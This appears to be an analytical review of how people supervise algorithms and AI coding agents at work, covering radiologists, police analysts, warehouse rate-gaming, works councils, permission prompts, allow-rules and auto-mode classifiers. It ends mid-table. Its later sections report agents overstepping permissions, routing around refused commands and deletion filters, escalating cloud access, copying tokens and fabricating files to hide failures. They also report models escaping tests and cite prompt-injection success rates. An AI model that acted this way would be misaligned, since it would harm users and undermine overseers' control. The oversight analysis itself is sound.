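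In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without reasons, which left her less certain. The lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They put effort into what Lebovitz and colleagues call *interrogation*, which means relating the AI's result to what they knew and could see. For example, if the software marks a spot that a radiologist has passed over, she can go back to the image and check whether it might be a blood vessel. Radiologists in the other two departments did not develop such practices and did not use the AI's results in their final decisions.

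Radiologists in all of these departments have the formal authority to reject the AI's result, so authority cannot explain the difference. It is hard to tell what does explain it, because the tasks and the tools also differed. A radiologist can look again at a spot on a lung scan, but an estimate of bone age is a single number for a whole hand, and if it differs from hers by a year, she may not know where to look for the reason. Time also matters, because interrogating a result takes longer than accepting or ignoring it.

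The radiologists who set the AI aside kept all their influence over the diagnosis, but they were not usefully supervising the AI, since they neither corrected its errors nor let it correct theirs. A hospital that counted disagreements with the AI would see active human control in those departments. The lung radiologists might appear more compliant, although they examined the AI's results more closely. A second opinion is useful only if the radiologist examines it closely, though doing so does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

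### Police analysts who came to decide what a prediction meant

When users cannot question a system, an organisation may appoint someone to explain it to them. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the Dutch police introduced an algorithm that predicted where and when crimes would occur. Intelligence officers had the job of translating its output for police managers, who decided how to deploy their officers.

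The translators' role grew in three stages. They started as messengers who passed on the predictions. Managers needed to know what the predictions meant, so the intelligence officers became interpreters who looked for explanations. If the algorithm flagged a neighbourhood for burglary, an officer might connect this with a known offender's release from prison. But the officers, like the managers, could not see how the algorithm had reached its result, so such an explanation might have nothing to do with the prediction. Finally, they became curators who selected what the managers would see and replaced some predictions with their own judgment.

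The intelligence officers had this influence after the algorithm was designed and before managers used its predictions. They had not built the algorithm and had no authority to command patrols, but a manager could not act on a prediction they had left out. Bachrach and Baratz described the same power in people who keep a matter off an agenda. The managers kept their formal authority and may have believed they were following an algorithm, although they were also partly following the officers' choices.

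The officers knew the district and its offenders, so their selections may have been better than the raw predictions. But those selections may also have sent patrols back to places the police already suspected. An ethnography can document the substitution but cannot measure its effect on crime. In either case, an audit of only the algorithm or only the managers' decisions would miss the step at which the outcome changed.

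In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and identified curators and brokers among the new occupations that algorithms create. They saw new possibilities for both control and resistance in these jobs. A firm that hires someone to explain its system's output may therefore give that person influence, whether or not it means to.

Other police officers affect the data itself. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), a thesis on the same police force, includes a chapter on officers who anticipated what they would have to record about their work on the street. Some avoided street work or departed from protocol as a result. If an officer avoids an incident because of the paperwork, it leaves no record, and checking a prediction later cannot restore it. Like the workers who entered homeless people's answers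 in Los Angeles, these officers handled single cases but influenced the data a system would have.

### Warehouse workers and the rate

Amazon's warehouse workers also produce the data that a system uses to evaluate them. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how American workers scan their badges, the goods and the shelves, so that software can calculate a "rate" in items per hour. According to the workers, a new picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, has to manage more than 200 items an hour. In peak season the figure rises to 420, or one item in less than nine seconds.

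The workers know a good deal about what the scanners register, and they share ways to exploit it.

| What the worker does | What happens in the system |
|---|---|
| Logs out when the shelves on a route are too far apart, waits five minutes and logs back in | The slow route goes to someone else, and the worker usually gets a better one |
| Prints the barcodes of items and shelves and scans them all in one place | The picking rate rises sharply |
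| Scans one of ten identical books ten times, then shelves all ten together | The average time per book falls |
| Scans an item at a friend's station while the friend is away | The friend's absence does not register |

The first trick passes a bad route to a colleague, while the third may save effort and help the warehouse, provided the worker has counted the books correctly. None of the tricks changes the required rate or how the software calculates it. Cheon and Erickson draw on Burawoy, as Cameron did in her account of drivers' confined choices. They argue that most of the tricks combine resistance with consent, because a worker who plays this game is still trying to reach the company's target. They doubt Amazon will stop tricks that keep productivity high, and they suspect workers kept quiet about some that it would want to stop.

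Managers have more influence over the record. If a worker scans nothing for a few minutes, the system logs "time off task", and she may have to explain the gap. A manager who accepts the explanation can clear the entry. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task would mean instant dismissal. The system once showed a worker on a break for an hour when she had been working. Her managers believed her, and she thought this was because she was on good terms with them. Another worker said that managers sometimes blamed him for gaps that were not his fault.

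By editing these records, managers supervise the algorithm's output decision by decision, and they can allow for a stopped conveyor belt. The editing also makes a worker's record depend on whether her manager likes her. The workers said that managers used the same functions to hide hours that would make the managers' own figures look bad. Some jobs, such as delivering empty containers to the pickers, involve so little scanning that managers enter the time by hand. Workers in those jobs have to deal with the manager because they cannot trick a scanner.

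Cheon and Erickson, who had no access to the warehouses, read posts in three online communities of workers over two years and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses, none of them a manager. People who discuss tricks online probably use more of them than their colleagues, and managers might describe the edited hours differently. The study is good evidence that these forms of influence exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

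### Workers' representatives and a tracking system

Workers who can object to a system before it is introduced should have less need for tricks to get around it. German law gives workers an unusually strong position. An employer needs the approval of its elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor performance. The council can also examine the system for physical and mental strain and for risks to employees' data. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a logistics company in Germany that introduced a system to record workers' movements.

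They divide such a project into three phases. In *goal formation*, the parties negotiate what the system is for. In *data production*, people decide what to measure and install the measuring instruments. In *data usage*, analysts interpret the results and recommend changes. The company depended on different people's knowledge in different phases. A conventional workplace leaves fewer digital traces than an app, so a firm has to create much of its data and may need the workers' help to interpret it.

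They also distinguish two aims that managers may have. A *workforce-oriented* system is meant to find unused minutes in each person's day, while a *process-oriented* one is meant to find problems such as bottlenecks and broken machines. If, for example, sensors show that packers stand still for 40 minutes a shift, a manager with the first aim might raise their targets, while one with the second might find out why the boxes arrive late. The researchers argue that strong workers' rights make the second aim more likely.

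Workers at the logistics company lost power because the project centralised knowledge of how the work was done, although managers had not set out to build a surveillance system. In the lean production methods common in industry, workers often help improve the process themselves, using simple tools such as stopwatches. If sensors and analysts take over, the workers' own account of where time goes may count for less, even when nobody uses the data against them.

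This result is some evidence against the claim that early choices matter most. The workers' side had a legal right to be heard at the start and the managers' aims were fairly benign, but much of the harm came from who could interpret the data later. To prevent this, a works council would have had to negotiate in the first phase over who would analyse the results, or also have a say in the third phase. A study of one company cannot show how often this happens, and the workers might have fared worse without a works council.

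### What employment changes

Hourly employees are paid for idle time, such as when a conveyor belt breaks, whereas Uber drivers are not paid while they wait for a request. This protects the employees' income but gives their employer a reason to measure every pause. Employees also have less choice than drivers, because they have to turn up for their shifts and take the route on their scanner, though they can log out and hope for a better route.

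The British and American drivers who lost their accounts had to persuade a distant company that it had made a mistake. Employees usually have a manager they can talk to, and a warehouse worker can sometimes clear her record in a conversation. The warehouse workers had mixed feelings about this. They felt subordinate to both the software and the manager, and found the manager less predictable.

Unions and works councils can negotiate over a system before anyone uses it, where the law or a collective agreement gives them that right. Platform workers have mostly had to strike, sue or seek publicity afterwards. But being an employee does not by itself secure a chance to negotiate beforehand. The Amazon workers were employees, and Cheon and Erickson found little collective action among them. The researchers thought this might be due to both the company's efforts against unions and the individual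 nature of the rates.

Colleagues who can explain a system are also less common than one might expect. The recruiters worked with the developers of their hiring tool, and the Dutch police gave managers a translator. But in the warehouses, people worked at separate stations, at a pace that left little time for conversation. Some learned how the company tracked them only when another worker told them, and they relied on online forums for advice, much as drivers do. Employees need someone who understands the system and time to talk to that person, and an employment contract does not guarantee either.

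Amazon's warehouses are probably an extreme case. Krzywdzinski and colleagues cite a review which found that conventional workplaces generally adopt only parts of algorithmic management, and seldom the most criticised parts, such as automated sanctions and dismissal. Broadly defined, however, the practice is already common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that about 90 per cent of American firms used at least one tool that instructed, monitored or evaluated workers. The average was 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent. A firm counts as a user whether its software times every movement or only helps a supervisor draw up the rota, so these figures are a poor measure of how much discretion workers have left.

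Many of the managers the OECD surveyed said the tools improved their decisions, though more than a quarter were concerned that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and a similar share found the tools' logic hard to follow. Managers know which software their firm has bought, but they are poorly placed to report how it affects the workers under it. A manager at the German logistics company could truthfully have answered that the firm did not intend to monitor its workers, and the survey would not have shown that those workers had lost power anyway.

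## Records of how people supervise AI agents at work

Companies that supply coding agents, such as Claude Code, can log each time a user approves or refuses an action or interrupts the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that AI agents take through the company's public API, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Records of agents at work are therefore mostly about software developers, who can test an agent's output more easily than a lawyer or a doctor could.

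### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program called a *harness*. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the harness carries it out and passes the result back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. The harness also issues the permission prompts, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is slang for letting an agent act without asking.)

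Suppose the engineer in the cloud-cost example wants a script that lists idle disks. She can ask the agent for a plan first, perhaps to download the billing records, write the script in Python and try it on one account. She approves the plan or sends it back. When the agent is ready to run the script, the harness shows her a permission prompt with the command. She can allow it, refuse it or click "don't ask again", which creates a standing rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt.

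The effect of such an *allow-rule* depends on how much it covers. A rule for one program that formats code permits very little. But if her rule covers every Python command, the harness will later run a script that deletes the disks without prompting her, just as it will run the one that lists them. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, or start the session in a "bypass" mode that turns the prompts off.

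Vendors' default settings affect how often a user has to decide whether an agent may act. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three (Codex, OpenCode and Cursor) changed files in the user's project without asking by default, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked first.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. We would expect a gap like this if people had more influence over an agent's work before it starts. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted because it describes the whole job in ordinary language. The command in a permission prompt shows one technical step, and refusing it may hold up half-finished work.

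The gap doesn't prove the claim, because plans and commands may differ in how often they deserve rejection. Suppose 2 per cent of commands and 50 per cent of plans are bad. Users who refuse 3 per cent of commands could then be stopping every bad one, while users who reject 39 per cent of plans would be letting through at least 11 bad plans in every hundred. In that case, users could be checking commands better than plans.

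A rejection also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. The engineer might reject a sound plan because it reminded her of a requirement she had forgotten to mention, or because she wanted more detail. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans or whether the revised plans led to better work.

Users also see many more commands than plans. At these rates, a session with one plan and 60 prompts would average 1.8 refused commands and 0.39 rejected plans. Users may therefore override single commands more often, even if each rejected plan changes more of the work. To compare the two kinds of check, researchers would need to plant serious flaws in both plans and commands. The evidence from planted errors so far covers only commands, and Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the flawed ones.

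Approving an agent's plan gives a user influence only if the agent follows it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which draws on those interviews, some developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But in 38 of 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, Zhong and colleagues found that the model had ignored an instruction. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session, though some reports may fall into both groups.

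### Standing rules in practice

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run almost any program on a computer. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for general tools such as Python, which it considers almost as permissive. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

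These developers used their rules very differently from the participants in Yan's experiment, who mostly chose "ask". The developers had presumably answered many prompts before writing a rule and wanted to stop answering them. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks altogether.

A broad allow-rule, set with one click, can approve thousands of later commands, which supports the view that early choices shape more outcomes than later checks do. But people may still make the early choice carelessly. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a developer turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

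Narrow rules have a different weakness, because a harness usually checks the text of a command, not its effect. A rule against `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from deleting the same files with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which this kind of filter failed.

Zhong and colleagues also attribute 130 of the 290 reports partly to fixed policies. Some policies allowed too much, while others blocked legitimate work until users disabled them. They conclude that rules set entirely in advance do not suit agents, because the files an agent needs vary with the task and are hard to predict. The reports are good evidence that such rules can fail outside the laboratory, but they cannot show how often, because people don't post complaints when a rule works, for example by preventing a deletion.

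### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how supervision varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

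Someone who approves each action seldom needs to interrupt the agent, because it already waits for her approval. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting becomes her main way to correct the agent while it works. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise agents, and the rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users simply stopped paying attention.

The study does not show that experience caused the change. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from other users when they started. Anthropic also notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

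Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 per cent the user changed the requirements. The first group gave the agent knowledge it lacked, which is the main argument for late control, while others had more to do with impatience or convenience.

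The agent also stops on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. The user then decides which approach to take, but from options the model has drawn up.

On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. People seem to supervise individual steps least on long jobs, where an early mistake can affect the most later work.

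Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because customers get more work out of agents that wait less for approval. The study also did not measure how many errors the interruptions prevented.

### What developers report about their own supervision

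For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The table shows how the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions supervise agents. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What practitioners report doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent as it works | 69.2% |
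| Checking the result after it finishes | 52.3% |
| Setting limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Letting it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

Just under half (47.7 per cent) believed they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. Some interviewees described the effect of deadlines. One said that if he had three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

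Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77 per cent looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at unexpected requests. Such selective scrutiny could explain the 97 per cent approval rate. A developer who quickly approves 95 routine test runs, studies five deletions and refuses three of them has approved 97 of 100 requests and supervised the agent well. But these are self-reports, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most.

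Refusing a request can also achieve less than a developer expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while it was debugging a program. It stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another route, which helps when the developer objects only to a particular command but defeats the purpose of refusing when she objects to the command's result. They suggest that a prompt should let her choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the value of a veto depends on what happens afterward, which a developer may not know with current prompts.

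Another complaint was about overly broad permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. The access he gave the agent had more effect on what it did than his instruction.

Developers also respond to the burden by moving some of their supervision to the start of the work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. They then looked for the same patterns in discussions on Reddit. Developers there concentrated their effort on planning, handed some checking to other agents and turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable instructions.

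The last of these habits connects late control to early control. An engineer who corrects the same mistake three times can write the correction into a file that the agent reads at the start of each task. This gives her more influence over future work, but she could not have written the instruction before seeing the mistake. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a similar process in a project where agents wrote and reviewed the code, and people added checks by trial and error as failures exposed gaps.

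The amount of code gives developers a practical reason to work this way. The case study cites a developer whose team went from changing a few hundred lines a week to changing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 20 to 40 hours to read a week's changes.

### Which sessions end in harm

Anthropic has also compared how often serious harm occurs under manual approval and in auto mode, where its classifier reviews actions. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For example, deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7.

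Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common harm is across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3 per cent would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they are more sensitive to something that happens there, 2.4 per cent would be 72. Auto mode would then look safer by Anthropic's measure despite having more harmful sessions. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

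Users also chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic recommends reviewing an agent's actions when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach level 7. The grading is also uncertain, because a model made both judgments and Anthropic gives no figures on how often people would agree with it. The comparison is consistent with the company's experiment on paid testers, but it is weak evidence by itself.

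The Zhong reports come from sources outside the vendors and cover 13 agents between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were complaints users posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers classified the causes of each report, using an AI agent to label most of them and checking its work.

| Contributing cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action, ignored an instruction or followed an attacker's | 168 |
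| The harness had weak safeguards or unsuitable policies | 218 |
| The user's review failed | 105 |

A report could have several causes. In 80 of the 105 cases involving review, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for a sensible decision. One permission prompt showed only the command `python3 setup.py`, which is routinely used to install software, and not the harmful code inside the file.

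Reports like these omit the cases in which a careful user refused a command and saved her files, so they cannot show how well review works on average. They do show that the user has to decide before the command runs, when she can see only its text, and that it may be too late by the time she can see the effect. Among the reports that mentioned recovery, 40 per cent involved some harm that the user could not reverse.

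Zhong and colleagues' solution is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent works without interruption, and the user then reviews a list of the files it changed or deleted. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject. The user can put off her decision until she knows more, although she could still overlook a bad change in a long list. The system still has to ask before some actions, because an agent that has read a password and sent it elsewhere cannot undo that.

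### When the vendor designs the reviewer

Automatic review transfers many of the user's decisions to the people who design the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that only read files run without review, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can usually reverse. A classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for approval.

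Anthropic wrote the instructions that tell the classifier how to interpret a user's request, and they are the same for everyone. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a project's code) does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. The user can edit three other parts of the instructions: which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic supplies default text for all three, so users can start without writing anything. In auto mode, Anthropic also suspends any user's allow-rule that is broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one permitting every Python command.

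The vendor also decides how cautious the reviewing classifier should be. The classifier runs a quick check first, then a slower one on anything it would block. Anthropic measured the effect of the second check.

| | Quick judgment only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
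| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second check, Claude Code blocks about 40 of every 10,000 ordinary actions instead of about 850, but it lets through more than twice the share of unwanted actions. A bank might prefer the more cautious version and a games studio the more relaxed one, but Anthropic chose the balance for both.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An engineer who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If she reviewed the action herself, she would know whether she had meant that. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those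 who review every action carefully.

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic announced in October that it would also become the default in most of its other apps. Users can switch it off, and a company's administrators can set the mode for all its users. Many people will probably keep the setting they are given, so the choice of default may affect more actions than any rule they write.

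How the vendor trains the model matters too. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an attacker hid instructions in web pages and other material. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 per cent of the time against Anthropic's latest models. Automatic review reduced these rates to 5.8 per cent and zero. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because the test compared its models with a competitor's.

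Other products make it harder to see who is deciding. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. The Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Needs approval", yet it once created a draft email under that setting without asking. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

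In the Claude example, a user who chose "Needs approval" could reasonably believe that she would make every decision, but a model made some of them for her. Michael and Roesner contrast this appearance of control with the control users actually have. Only six of the 21 research proposals plainly let users change or withdraw a permission later, so the proposals were not clearly better.

### How AI companies supervise their own agents

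Anthropic, which uses Claude Code for its own engineering, reports that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. The agents probably needed less correction, because we would expect more failures if employees had just become less attentive. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, and employees may have changed what they asked it to do.

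Auto mode is now also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic. The company describes three actions that the classifier stopped there. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site. Anthropic selected these examples to promote the feature. It does not report how many harmful actions got past the classifier or how often an employee stopped one first.

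Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes incidents that nobody stopped in time. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. OpenAI has disclosed less about outcomes in the sources that Salerno and colleagues cite, but says it logs what Codex does and centrally manages limits on where it can act.

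In the third case that Anthropic's classifier stopped, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The objective was clear and modest, but it did not limit the agent's methods. Michael and Roesner cite 2026 press reports of more serious cases, including Claude models that got out of their tests and broke into three organisations' systems.

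## What the platform studies suggest for AI agents used inside a firm

The platform studies suggest three different comparisons between Uber drivers and the people and agents inside a firm. An engineer who approves an agent's actions somewhat resembles a driver who accepts rides, since both spend much of the day answering requests from software, but Cameron's findings about drivers may not fully apply to the engineer. The agent also resembles a driver, with the firm in Uber's place. An employee whose shifts or scores come from software is in much the same position as a driver. A firm that confuses these comparisons may choose the wrong remedy. For example, an appeals process helps an employee with an unfair score but does nothing for an engineer whose permission prompt shows only a serial number.

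### The employee who approves actions as a driver who accepts rides

The drivers Cameron studied felt that they were making important choices, although Uber had set the terms. An engineer who uses an AI agent can be in a similar position. Anthropic says that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when they answer permission prompts, but other people may have chosen the agent, its tools and its defaults. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had to connect the agent and had probably chosen the model too. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees.

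A person can also be busy with an agent without having much influence over it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not expose the problem or misread the evidence of it.

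Those results are about confidence, and it is less clear that approving actions makes people feel in control. In Yan's experiment, people who answered more prompts did not feel reliably more in control. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But they felt less in control and found the work mentally demanding. Supervising improved the results but did not give them the satisfaction that Cameron saw in drivers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also cites three systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone.

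The engineer also has powers that a driver lacks. A driver cannot rewrite Uber's rules for assigning trips, but many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted the plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces or wrote part of the code themselves. One called a file of standing instructions "the most important asset". The same person then makes the early choices and the later checks, so narrow prompts matter less. Other developers in the study used the default settings and thought they had little control, so the comparison with drivers fits them better.

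Refusing also has different effects for a driver and an engineer. When a driver declines a ride, Uber can offer it to someone else and the passenger usually still gets home, so the refusal affects the driver more than the service. When an engineer refuses to let an agent delete a disk, the disk remains unless the agent finds another way to delete it. The engineer can often stop the agent and lose only some time, whereas a driver who logs off stops earning. One developer found that agents seldom recovered when corrected halfway through a task, so it was more practical to stop and restart them with a better prompt.

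An engineer has some reason to check an agent's work carefully, because her salary does not come from the agent and she may have to repair whatever it breaks. But if her manager counts finished changes, she also has a reason to approve quickly. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25 per cent more code changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the work is approved. This is hard to arrange, because the person who understands a job best is often the one waiting for it to be finished.

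These parallels are inferences from separate studies of drivers and software users. They suggest that a firm should find out who sets the options an engineer can choose from, but they do not show that her approvals are worthless.

### The agent as a worker on a platform

A firm sets an agent's task, limits and measure of success, much as Uber does for a driver. Agents and workers can both satisfy such a measure without serving its purpose. Amazon warehouse workers, for example, raised their measured rate by scanning one book ten times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating files.

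Approval can become such a measure too. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries. The paper bases this argument on research into flattering chatbots and does not test it on working agents.

Workers may game a rate to earn more, rest or keep their jobs. An agent doesn't need to earn a living, so research on why drivers cooperate, quit or strike is of little use for predicting how agents behave. Firms can also test agents in ways they could not test people, such as running the same job a hundred times on a copy of their data to see what the agent sacrifices to improve its score.

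Secrecy also affects workers and AI agents differently. Rahman's *Inside the Invisible Cage* describes how employers can use algorithms to change rules without giving workers notice, an explanation or recourse. Workers who do not know the criteria they are judged by have to guess how to protect their income. Hiding some test cases from an AI agent threatens nobody's income and makes it harder for the agent to tailor its work to the test. The firm should still explain its full aim to the agent.

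This matters most when nobody supervises the individual steps. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle developer Nuro uses agents that work overnight to improve scores on evaluation measures and return finished changes by morning. Engineers review those changes, but the choice of measures has presumably already determined much of what they see.

### Employees whom AI assigns or rates

Cameron expects algorithmic management to spread well beyond drivers. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she says it has already reached white-collar work through tools that track keystrokes and software that records customers' ratings.

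In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used such systems. They identified three roles for the AI and found that workers needed different things from each.

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software marks a possible problem on a scan | The radiologist | Warnings about when the software may be unreliable, with detail suited to their expertise |
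| Arbiter | Loan software refuses an applicant | The software, though a banker has to explain the refusal | Reasons they can pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
| Manager | Scheduling software assigns restaurant staff to stations | The software by default, and departing from it needs a justification | The criteria, patterns over time and a way to challenge them |

A loan officer described two customers in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and he could only apologise. Bank staff also knew of bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters but had few ways to record these circumstances in the system. Lee and colleagues use the term *accountability–authority asymmetry* for cases like this, in which a worker must answer for an outcome that someone or something else decided.

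Employees under an AI manager were most like the drivers in the platform studies. A crew member at a chain wondered why one colleague always worked at the bar. Explaining a single shift would not have answered him, because his complaint was about the pattern. A recruiting director said that once the software had made a recommendation, choosing anything else felt like "the decision that needs defending".

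These employees had some freedom that drivers lack. The crew followed the schedule for a while after each inspection and then went back to their own arrangements. But the employees' work depended on one another's. A supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. Giving employees more freedom to depart from the software could therefore make their colleagues' jobs harder.

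The study cannot separate the AI's role from the type of work, because all the assistants were in healthcare, all the arbiters in finance and all the managers in the group that Lee and colleagues labelled "management". Most of the systems also made recommendations, schedules or loan decisions rather than carrying out long tasks with tools as AI agents do.

One agent can have several of these roles. In the cloud-cost example, it may ask an engineer to approve a deletion and later send her a ticket. If her manager ranks engineers by how quickly they close those tickets, she both supervises the agent and works under it. A firm that examined only her approvals would miss the second relationship.

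Workers' stated preferences also vary with the task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports that American workers wanted agents to take over low-value or burdensome tasks, but some worried about losing creative control or their say in decisions. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of recorded language model use. Adoption had not followed workers' preferences at that point, though it may have changed since.

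### Four predictions that a firm could test

A firm could test these inferences with its own engineers, using copies of its systems and planted faults where real mistakes would be costly.

| Prediction | What to randomise | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
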